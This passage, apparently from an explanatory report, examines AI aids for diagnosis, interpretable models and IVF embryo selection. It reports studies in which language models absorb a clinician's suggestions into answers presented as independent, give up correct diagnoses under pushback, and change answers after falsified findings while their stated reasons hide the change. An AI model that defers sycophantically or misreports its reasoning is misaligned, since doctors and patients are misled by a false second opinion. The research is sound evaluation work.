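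They took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the discussion of the diagnosis. They gave the cases to eight models in 21 variants, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant listed three to seven possible diagnoses and the next diagnostic steps, and repeated this 20 times per case under each of three conditions:

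- the case alone
- the case with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, which included the right diagnosis
- the case with a misleading list, from which the researchers had deleted the right diagnosis and in which they had replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest

Whenever a clinician's list was present, the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

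The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 variants improved. Some of that gain came from copying, because the list included the right diagnosis. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4. With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

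The misleading list left out the right diagnosis without arguing against it, and models that would have named the disease on their own then left it out too. A doctor who has not thought of a disease may therefore not get the reminder she consulted the model for.

Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" when a language model absorbs the clinician's own suggestions into an answer presented as independent. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with an expert's list rose from 65.8% before the models saw the list to 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers also gave GPT-4o lists that practising clinicians had written for six other cases, and the share of its answers with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

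If the emergency doctor mentions heart failure and the model then lists it first, she cannot tell whether it would have done so anyway. Plain agreement ("you're right") would remind her that the diagnosis was her idea, but a steered answer reads like a second opinion. She may feel surer of her diagnosis without any new evidence for it.

In a different test, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with a model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The clinician gave five reasons for another diagnosis, which was the right one if the model had been wrong and a plausible wrong one if the model had been right.

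| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one | Chance that the clinician is right if the model gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

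The last column is calculated from the other two by dividing the first percentage by the sum of both. This gives the chance if either the clinician or the model is right and each was equally likely to be right before the argument.

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument, so a change is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning seldom changed its diagnosis, and when it does, the doctor has some reason to feel more confident. The doctor learns less when it keeps its diagnosis, because it also kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong ones. On the same assumptions, this lowers the doctor's chance of being right only from 50% to about 44%.

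The way a clinician argues also affects how often a model gives up a correct diagnosis, and the effect differs between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the clinician simply asserted a wrong one, and 45.7% of the time when she gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in more often to bare assertions (73.9%) than to reasoned arguments (42.9%). The clinician's arguments in these tests were short and polished, and no real doctor made a decision based on the replies. The newest models in the study were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, so later ones may behave differently.

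### Passing on another reader's finding

The doctor might paste the hospital model's label into the conversation, or mention that a colleague read the film as pneumonia. If the language model then agrees, two readers will seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested this on four Claude models in August 2026. Each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. The researchers then supplied a false finding that contradicted the right answer, either through an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table counts only cases in which the model's first answer was right.

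| Model | Cases | Gave up the right answer after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

Sonnet 5 appeared to resist the tool partly because it did not always call it. It received the tool's false finding in eight cases and changed its answer in three of them.

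Gaube and colleagues found that doctors followed wrong advice equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a radiologist. These models seem to be swayed more by the radiologist, but the stated source may not be the cause. The radiologist's sentence arrived in the user's message, while the tool's finding arrived as formatted data that the model had to request. The models may give more weight to anything in the user's message. If so, a hospital model's label could sway them as strongly as the radiologist's sentence did when the doctor pastes it in herself.

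The models' written reasons gave almost no sign that an answer had changed. Roy and colleagues used a language model to search those reasons for any mention of a conflict with the false finding. It found none in ten of the 11 groups of abandoned answers, and two in the remaining group of 13. On one chest film, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed. After the radiologist's sentence, it reported that the dome shape was lost. A doctor who read only the second description would take it for a confident reading of the film.

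This pilot stopped at 20 of a planned 251 cases, so the percentages are rough. It includes Opus 5, the newest model in any test described here. The three weaker models followed the tool less often when instructed to check automated findings against the image, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

### Asking again, and admitting doubt

A doctor who wants a fresh answer has to start a new conversation, because a language model takes everything earlier in the conversation as input, including its previous answer and the doctor's opinion. If three new conversations give three different diagnoses, such as pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lungs, the doctor knows not to rely on any one of them. If the model diagnoses pneumonia all three times, its answer is consistent but may still be wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that consistent answers can also hide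 the fact that the model constructed its reasoning afterwards to justify them.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether running a model repeatedly could filter out the harmful next steps it took from their misleading lists. Clinicians had graded 246 of these steps by the worst harm they could cause, from mild to death. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs. When the researchers kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, this fell to 5.3%, although the figure for GPT-4o was still 29.6%. The filter cut severe steps from 41.0% to 9.7%, moderate ones from 54.6% to 23.0%, and mild ones from 58.4% to 21.8%. It also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps from the expert's lists.

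These figures overstate the benefit for a doctor who would otherwise ask once, because the starting percentages include steps that appeared in only one of 20 runs. If a harmful suggestion appears in 30% of runs, she would see it 30% of the time by asking once, about 22% of the time by taking the majority of three runs, and about 2% of the time by taking the majority of 20. But if the suggestion appears in 70% of runs, the majority of 20 would include it about 95% of the time. Repetition therefore helps remove errors that appear in a minority of runs, but it makes errors that appear in most runs look more certain. A hospital could build 20 runs into its software, but a doctor with a breathless patient is unlikely to do them by hand.

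A clinician can reduce the harm from a misleading list of diagnoses by adding one sentence that admits doubt. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had the clinician say, before her list, that she was not confident in her reasoning. The misleading list had lowered how often GPT-5 included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement closed that gap. Sonnet 4.5 had dropped from 70.5% to 67.3%, and rose to 73.0% with the statement. The models still benefited from a good list when the statement preceded it, so a doctor who is right loses little by sounding unsure.

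The researchers also tried telling the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician, and tried combining the two messages. Across these approaches and the three models, the share of mildly harmful steps that a model repeated at least once fell from 53.1% to 20.7%. For potentially fatal steps, the share fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and one of the approaches raised it with GPT-5, from 40.7% to 51.9%.

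The doctor can avoid steering the model by getting its answer before she gives her own, but she then risks anchoring on the model's answer. A later section describes a trial that compared the two orders.

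## Models built so that their reasoning can be read

A language model can give reasons that played no part in its answer. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the steps it shows are the calculation that produces its answer. If the emergency doctor finds a wrong step, she has found a real fault in that calculation, and in some designs she can correct it and get a new answer straight away.

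### What the clinician sees in four designs

A points score adds a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. According to Rudin, physicians have developed hundreds of these scores. CURB-65, for example, gives a patient with pneumonia one point each for confusion, a high level of urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. The higher the total, the more likely the patient is to die. A doctor can check every entry against the patient and redo the sum in her head. But the score doesn't test whether the patient has pneumonia. The 74-year-old man does not have it, but he would still get a point for his age and perhaps another for his breathing, and the total would be converted into an estimate of his risk from pneumonia.

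Software can also choose the items and the points. Rudin describes a method that searches for the score with the lowest value of:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of items

When λ is 0.01, the software adds an item only if the item lowers the error by at least one percentage point, which keeps the score short enough to read.

An additive model replaces the points with curves. CURB-65 treats a man of 66 and a man of 96 alike, whereas a curve for age can rise slowly at first and then steeply. The model adds up the readings from all the curves:

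log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + f₃(urea) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Models of this kind had been much less accurate than more complex ones, so Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added a few terms that each depend on two variables. A clinician finds her patient's age on the horizontal axis and reads off how much it added to his risk. She can correct a wrong age or laboratory value, but only the developers can redraw a curve. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, gives an example of repairing the age curve for people over 100 by not letting the risk fall as age rises. He also warns that jumps at round numbers nearly always come from human behaviour or policy, not biology.

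An image model can compare parts of a new picture with stored examples. Barnett, Schwartz and Tao (2021) built IAIA-BL to classify the edges of lumps in mammograms, since a spiky edge suggests cancer and a smooth one suggests a harmless lump. The model shows the radiologist which part of the edge it used and which past case that part resembles. She can reject the comparison if the two edges look different to her, or if the model has matched something other than the edge. IAIA-BL classified edges as accurately as an opaque network that Barnett and colleagues trained on the same data.

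The paper *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the opaque network also used parts of the image well away from the lump. IAIA-BL agreed with the physician who labelled the test films more closely than physicians in earlier studies had agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The same physician presumably also labelled the films the model learned from, which would make this result less impressive.

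In a concept bottleneck, a neural network first reads the image and fills in a list of named findings, such as "enlarged heart". A second, usually much simpler model then predicts the diagnosis from the list alone. The clinician sees the list and can change any entry, and if they do, the software recomputes the diagnosis.

### Correcting a misread finding

Suppose the emergency doctor's pneumonia model were a concept bottleneck that used three findings to choose only between pneumonia and heart failure. The weights here are invented; positive ones favour pneumonia and negative ones favour heart failure.

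| Finding | Weight | Model's reading | Contribution | After her correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Patchy haze | +1.5 | Present | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Enlarged heart | −2.3 | Absent | 0 | −2.3 |
| Fluid around both lungs | −1.2 | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.9** | **−0.4** |

The model converts the total, t, into a probability of pneumonia with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). A total of 1.9 gives 87%. The doctor looks at the film, sees that the heart is enlarged, and changes that entry. The total falls to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, so heart failure is now the more likely diagnosis. Correcting the error has led her to the right answer, which a heat map would not have given her.

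Portable X-rays make the heart look larger than it is, so she could just as quickly turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one by marking a normal heart as enlarged. An ultrasound scan would show which entry is correct.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another kind of correction, in which the user edits the picture. For instance, if the model misses faint dots on a photograph of skin, the user can darken them until the model detects them.

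Developers usually test corrections without involving people. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, software replaces the predicted findings with the true ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test in which software strengthened every finding that the image's labels listed as present. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this corrected 41% of the model's errors and changed 2.7% of its right answers. On photographs of birds, it corrected 61% of the errors and changed 9.9% of the right answers.

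These are roughly the catch rate and wrongful override rate of a user who always knows which findings are present and leaves the diagnosis to the model. Even this user would leave 59% of the errors on ImageNet and 39% of those on the bird photographs uncorrected. Other ways of entering corrections might fix more, but real users will also misread some findings.

### Errors that the list does not show

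Suppose instead that the man's heart is normal in size, as it can be when heart failure comes on suddenly. His film shows thin horizontal lines at the edges of the lungs, a typical sign of fluid from a failing heart, but the designers left these lines off the list. All three readings are now correct, so the doctor has none to fix, but the model still gives pneumonia an 87% chance. To catch this error, she has to notice the lines herself and realize that the list omits them.

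IAIA-BL has the same limitation, because its designers restricted it to the edge of a lump. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but radiologists can also consider the density of the lump and the tissue around it.

The list may also leave out some of what the model used. Many concept bottlenecks pass on a number between 0 and 1 for each finding, and small differences in those numbers can encode other information about the image. If values of 0.31 for "enlarged heart" came mostly from films taken on portable machines and values of 0.34 from other films, the second stage could learn to use the type of machine as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that a model that bypasses its findings in a way like this should respond less when a user corrects them. A doctor who changed an entry in a plausible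 list would then see little change in the diagnosis.

She also cannot follow how the network classified the heart as normal, because the stage that processes the image is still opaque. The way IAIA-BL computes the similarity of two edges is opaque too. With images, interpretable models therefore let clinicians check the network's findings against the image, but not follow how it reached them.

### The rule that asthma protects people with pneumonia

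The best-known error that a readable model has exposed comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. Another method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

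The pattern was real. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, their risk was lower only because of that treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

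The developers, rather than clinicians at the bedside, caught the error by reading the rules before any hospital used the models. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but the developers could not check, and they worried that it might have learned other bad patterns they had not found in the rules. They judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model.

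In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) argued for models that people can understand, check and edit, and applied additive models to pneumonia. In a 2022 talk, Caruana listed odd patterns that an additive model had learned from the pneumonia data. A history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway all appeared to lower the risk of death.

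Reading the model was enough to expose these patterns because any doctor would find them strange. A doctor who saw only a low risk score for one asthmatic patient might still have admitted him, because she knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But she would not have learned that the model was wrong about every patient like him.

Caruana says the original model was correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment. Other patients' chances of survival also depended on how doctors treated them, so removing the asthma effect would not make the model suitable for deciding who needs care. Reading a model can mislead someone who assumes a pattern in the data is a cause.

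### Whether hospitals should insist on readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The argument has five premises.

1. Interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS did with its 130 or more entries. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more.
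2. A separate explanation can never match an opaque model everywhere.
3. Even an accurate explanation, such as a heat map, may leave out too much to be useful.
4. People often have information that the model lacks, and with an opaque model they cannot tell how much to adjust the score for it.
5. Complicated models with many inputs, and explanations on top, give people more chances to make mistakes.

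The fourth premise fits an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists treated the model's prediction as separate evidence even though it was based on the same film they were reading. A points score would show the emergency doctor which facts she still has to weigh. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disputes how much the second and third premises prove, since an approximate explanation can still improve a clinician's understanding and decisions.

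The first premise is the most contested. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that readable models are often significantly less accurate, and they developed additive models to narrow the gap. The IAIA-BL result supports Rudin on one narrow task. Rudin wrote in 2018 about models for tabular data and images, and none of the four designs can answer a typed question about a patient the way a language model can.

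Opponents reply that tests can justify trust in a model that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly how lithium steadies mood. They trust such drugs because patients who take them do better. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, and gave up the practice only after trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can read it will miss diagnoses that a more accurate one would have made.

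Durán and Jongsma made a related argument in 2021, called computational reliabilism. They argued that a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the model reliably produces correct ones. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the software, checking that its results hold up when conditions change, looking at its record in use, and asking experts in the field. None of this requires following the model's calculation. They add that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it, because treatment also depends on values, such as what the patient wants.

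In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend choosing readable models even when they are less accurate. They argue that clinicians may prefer these models, and that a more accurate model does no good if clinicians will not use it. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation.

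The two sides disagree mainly over what to do when an interpretable model performs somewhat worse than an opaque one. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid an opaque model only when an interpretable one performs equally well, so no patient would have to accept a less accurate model. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. Rudin concedes that companies might lose profits they now make from secret models, and that applying a rule too broadly could drive some of them away.

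The model's accuracy alone cannot settle that, because clinicians will be working with it. In the earlier example of a model with 90% accuracy, a clinician who caught 40% of its errors and overrode 5% of its right answers was right 89.5% of the time. If a readable model were only 88% accurate, but clinicians caught 55% of its errors and overrode 3% of its right answers, they would be right 92% of the time. Experiments are needed to test whether readable models improve those two rates.

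### Experiments with people who use readable models

The largest set of experiments goes against the idea. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 lay people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some participants could see how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

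Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see this amount nevertheless stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the American average, had the same result.

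Participants who saw a model with only two inputs predicted its output better than other participants did, so they had understood it. But they did not follow it more closely when it was right.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the readable version no longer did worse. In a fourth, the readable model again made people worse at correcting the price, but there was no significant difference among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results fit that explanation, but seeing the sum may also have made the high price seem justified.

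The researchers could read the model, so they saw how much weight it gave to bathrooms and chose apartments with extra ones, knowing it would overprice them. In both this study and the asthma case, people found the model's fault by examining the model as a whole. The study's participants, who examined one apartment at a time, mostly missed it. Clinicians may do better, because they know far more about their patients than these participants knew about apartments.

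Newer experiments let people correct the model as well as read its reasoning, and their results are more encouraging. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested 705 lay people on two tasks. One was to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using findings such as "time pressure". The other was to tell apart two species of sparrow, using findings such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

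| What participants saw | Accuracy with emails | Accuracy with sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its findings | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and findings they could change | 83% | 83% |

The overall differences between the three groups with a model were not significant. Because each task had only two possible answers, the catch rate is how often people were right when the model was wrong. For emails, it was 55% when people saw only the answer and 68% when they also saw the findings, a difference that was just significant. For sparrows, the findings did not significantly change the catch rate.

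Participants mostly corrected the right entries. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the findings that the model had misread and 5% of those it had read correctly. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a finding is present, the figures were 22% and 9%. Even in the easier sparrow task, about two-thirds of the misread findings went uncorrected, and roughly a third of the participants never changed anything.

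Participants who made changes in the sparrow task were right 86% of the time overall, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because leaving out those who made no changes did not improve the results for emails.

There is very little evidence from clinicians. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look like melanoma. The model listed 22 possible findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each. It was right about seven of the ten photographs.

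Seven of the 12 clinicians moved the sliders, making 93 changes, of which only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the list of findings more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. The model evidently weighted the findings differently than a dermatologist would. Its second stage was a small neural network instead of a simple sum, so the clinicians could discover the weights only by trying the sliders.

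Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Clinicians agreed with the model less often on photographs where they had moved a slider, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were better at judging when to trust it. It could equally be that clinicians moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

Together, the 12 clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's first answer 77.5% of the time. If they always chose one of the two diagnoses, they must have rejected about half of the model's wrong answers and about a tenth of its right ones. They were more accurate than the model, but the study didn't test clinicians without the model or with only its answer, so the 12 might have done just as well alone.

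The melanoma model described earlier resembles a concept bottleneck in that it names and outlines the characteristics it finds. The 2025 study of it did not establish whether dermatologists caught more of its errors. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians the same wrong answers from a readable model and an opaque one, and count how many they correct with each.

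## Embryo selection, where feedback comes late

In the emergency department, a heart ultrasound can show within minutes that the pneumonia label was wrong. An embryologist, the lab specialist who grows the embryos and picks one for the patient, waits weeks for a result. Even then, she doesn't learn whether another embryo would have done better.

### How embryologists and models choose

In IVF, a doctor collects eggs from the ovaries, and the laboratory fertilises them and keeps the embryos in an incubator for five or six days. By then some have become blastocysts, hollow balls of cells with an inner clump that may grow into a fetus and an outer layer that may help form the placenta. In the trial reported in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024), patients had about five blastocysts each on day 5. Clinics often transfer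 one embryo to the womb, to avoid a twin pregnancy, and freeze the other usable ones.

Embryologists choose embryos mainly by appearance. The common Gardner system gives a blastocyst a number from 1 to 6 for how far it has expanded and a letter from A to C for each of its two cell groups. A grade of 4AA, for example, is good. If the incubator has a time-lapse camera, the embryologist can also see when the cells divided.

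About two weeks after the transfer, a blood test shows whether the embryo has implanted, and a scan some weeks after that shows whether there is a heartbeat. Any birth comes months later. When a transfer fails, the cause may be the embryo's chromosomes, the womb or something nobody measured.

iDAScore, made by the Danish-Swedish company Vitrolife, does the grading without human input. The version in the trial took 128 images of each embryo, filmed from 12 to 140 hours after fertilisation began, and a neural network turned them into a single score. The embryologist sees the score and the ranking that follows from it. The score is not a percentage chance of pregnancy. Half of the embryos that iDAScore selected in the trial scored 9.3 or more, on a scale that ends at 9.9, but fewer than half of the women in that group became pregnant.

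### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose a patient has two good blastocysts, A and B. The model ranks A first, the embryologist transfers it and freezes B, and the patient does not become pregnant. The model was wrong only if B would have implanted. If the clinic transfers B a few months later and it implants, that is some evidence of an error, but the womb may also have been more receptive that month. If A does implant, the clinic may never transfer B, and nobody will find out whether it was just as good.

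Researchers therefore cannot calculate the catch rate or the wrongful override rate from ordinary patient records. Missing outcomes also affect the model's training. Developers trained the first version of iDAScore on films of 115,832 embryos, but only 14,644 had been transferred and had a known outcome. For the other 87%, a developer can only assume an outcome, for instance that the embryos embryologists discarded would have failed. A model trained that way partly learns to repeat embryologists' past choices. Once clinics follow its rankings, the embryos it wrongly scores low are the least likely to be transferred, so the next training set is least likely to include the outcomes that would correct it.

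An embryologist might hope to notice a weak model from her overall results instead. Suppose her own choices lead to pregnancy in 46% of transfers and the model's in 43%. In a clinic that does 1,000 transfers a year, following the model would mean 30 fewer pregnancies from those transfers. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is:

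n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.46 and p₂ = 0.43, this gives 7.84 × 0.4935 / 0.0009, or about 4,300 transfers per group. An embryologist who handled 300 transfers a year, half by each method, would need almost 29 years. In one year she could reliably detect only a gap of about 16 percentage points. She would also have to assign patients to the two methods at random, because otherwise a difference in results might only reflect older patients in the model's group.

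The physicians who misjudged a useless drug in Vinas and colleagues' experiment learned the result immediately. An embryologist learns the result late and for one embryo at a time, and chance affects it so much that she cannot tell from experience that a score is slightly wrong.

Feedback is better for models that predict whether an embryo has the normal number of chromosomes. A laboratory can check the prediction by testing a few cells from any embryo, including one it never transfers. In *Towards Automation in IVF* (2023), researchers ran iDAScore on 3,604 blastocysts after embryologists had made their choices. Its AUC was 0.60 for normal chromosomes and 0.66 for live birth, roughly the same as embryologists achieve.

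### The case against opaque embryo scores

*Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection* (Afnan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against using such scores. It applies co-author Rudin's general argument for interpretable models to IVF. At the time, nobody had published a randomised trial of AI embryo selection. Existing studies showed that models could tell good embryos from poor ones, but not necessarily that they could choose between embryos of similar quality, which is what clinics need.

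Part of their argument concerns hidden confounders, which are factors that affect the outcome and also leave traces in the images. The woman's age could be one. Older women become pregnant less often, and if their embryos look slightly different, a model could learn to estimate age from the film. That would raise its AUC on embryos from many women but would not help it choose between embryos from one woman. Similarly, a feature of the clinic's camera would raise or lower all of a patient's scores together and might leave their order unchanged. A shortcut changes the choice when it differs between embryos from the same patient, as a bubble beside one of them would.

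This makes errors hard to trace. If a model ranks a ragged embryo above a smooth one, the embryologist cannot tell whether it has mistaken debris for cells or found something she missed. She has no finding to check, so she can only look at the same film again. Afnan and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for a poor choice when nobody can explain how the model made it.

Their other main objection concerns values. The developers decide what a good embryo is when they choose what the model should predict. Vitrolife trained iDAScore to predict a pregnancy with a heartbeat, but a woman who has had three miscarriages might care more about the chance that the pregnancy lasts. If male and female embryos develop at slightly different speeds, a model might also favour one sex without the patient or the clinic having chosen this. Afnan and colleagues call this paternalistic, because the model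 would apply somebody else's priorities without the patient knowing. With a readable score, she could at least ask which factors counted and how much.

Illingworth and colleagues cite a retrospective study of live births that found slightly more boys at higher iDAScores, but the difference was not significant. Their own trial found no significant difference either. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one visible trait in one model, and researchers can only test for biases they have thought of.

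### Human grading is hard to explain too

Defenders of the models reply that embryologists' judgments are hard to explain too. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo per patient for 100 patients, and all ten agreed in only half of the cases. In another study, training in a shared grading system only partly improved agreement. When one embryologist grades a blastocyst's inner cell mass an A and another grades it a B, neither can fully explain why.

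A fixed model always gives the same film the same score. Its scores also correlate strongly with the features that embryologists use, which Illingworth and colleagues take as a sign that it uses similar information. That is plausible for most embryos, but it offers little help with the ones an embryologist would need to check, which are those where she and the model disagree.

Bioethicist Julian Koplin and colleagues reviewed the objections in 2025 and concluded that they do not amount to arguments against using AI to assess embryos. According to Dawn's *AI tools help choose best embryos for in vitro fertilisation* (2025), they want clinics to tell patients when AI is used and, ideally, to let them opt out, because some patients may morally object to software helping to decide which child they have.

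The inconsistency of embryologists is a good reason to standardise their methods, but an opaque model is only one way to do that. Embryologists who disagree about a grade can point to the cells and argue, and a clinic can write down a rule for choosing embryos by grade. The reply is stronger where it appeals to results. If patients whose embryos the model chose became pregnant more often, many would accept a choice that nobody could explain. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that developers must test a model in real use, preferably in a randomised trial, and Afnan and colleagues wanted randomised trials for readable models too.

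### The iDAScore trial

Before the first trial of a model like iDAScore, the evidence seemed to favor AI. *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists* (2023), a systematic review of studies up to January 2022, found that AI had outperformed clinical teams in every study that compared them. Almost all of those studies used old records, which had outcomes only for embryos that an embryologist had already picked.

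Illingworth and colleagues ran their trial at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe between January 2020 and September 2022. It included 1,066 women under 42 who had at least two early blastocysts on day 5. For each woman, an embryologist first chose an embryo by its Gardner grade, following a written order of priority. A computer then assigned her at random to receive either that embryo or the one with the highest iDAScore. Neither she nor her doctor knew which method had been used.

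| Outcome | iDAScore (533 women) | Embryologist (533 women) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy with a heartbeat | 46.5% | 48.2% | −1.7 points (−7.7 to 4.3) |
| Live birth | 39.8% | 43.5% | about −4 points (−9.9 to 2.2) |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, defined as iDAScore lowering the pregnancy rate by no more than five percentage points. It did not show this, because the confidence interval includes losses of up to 7.7 points. It also did not show that iDAScore was worse, because the interval includes gains of up to 4.3 points.

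Illingworth and colleagues attribute this partly to the pregnancy rate in the group where embryologists chose the embryos, which was 48.2% rather than the expected 35.4%. Rates nearer 50% vary only slightly more by chance. A bigger problem was that they had planned the trial assuming iDAScore would raise the pregnancy rate by five points. Had they assumed the two methods were equally good, the same calculation would have called for about 1,900 women per group at the expected pregnancy rate and 2,100 at the actual one. With 533 per group, the confidence interval extends six points either side of the result, so iDAScore had to finish at least one point ahead to pass. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that a new trial would need about 7,800 women if iDAScore is 1.7 points worse.

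The two methods chose the same embryo for 65.8% of the women in the iDAScore group. The model's choice could help or harm only the remaining third, so a difference of 1.7 points across the whole group would mean about five points among them. Researchers could run a smaller trial by applying both methods to every woman and randomising only those for whom the choices differed. An overall gap of three points would be nearly nine among those women, so the trial would need to randomise about 1,000 women, from about 2,900 screened, instead of 8,600.

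Among women whose embryos were all frozen before the first transfer, iDAScore unexpectedly did worse than embryologists: 49.5% became pregnant with its choice and 61.3% with the embryologist's. With fresh embryos, iDAScore did better, by 48.1% to 44.5%. iDAScore may have given higher scores to embryos that survive freezing less well, or done worse with the larger number of embryos that women in the frozen group had, but the gap could also be chance. An embryologist who saw only the scores would have had no warning of it.

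iDAScore did save time. In a smaller comparison, choosing from a patient's embryos took an average of 21 seconds with the model and 208 seconds by hand. Vitrolife paid for the trial and its employees helped to design it and write the report, though independent groups collected and analysed the data.

The trial compared iDAScore, an AI model, with embryologists. The embryologists could not reject the model's choice, so the results do not show how often they would have caught its errors.

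### Trials since 2024

A second trial, LOTUS, had a better result for AI. Chang reports that it randomised 442 patients at seven US clinics and met its test for non-inferiority on pregnancy rates. It was too small to test whether AI raised the pregnancy rate, and the conference report of the result had not been peer reviewed.

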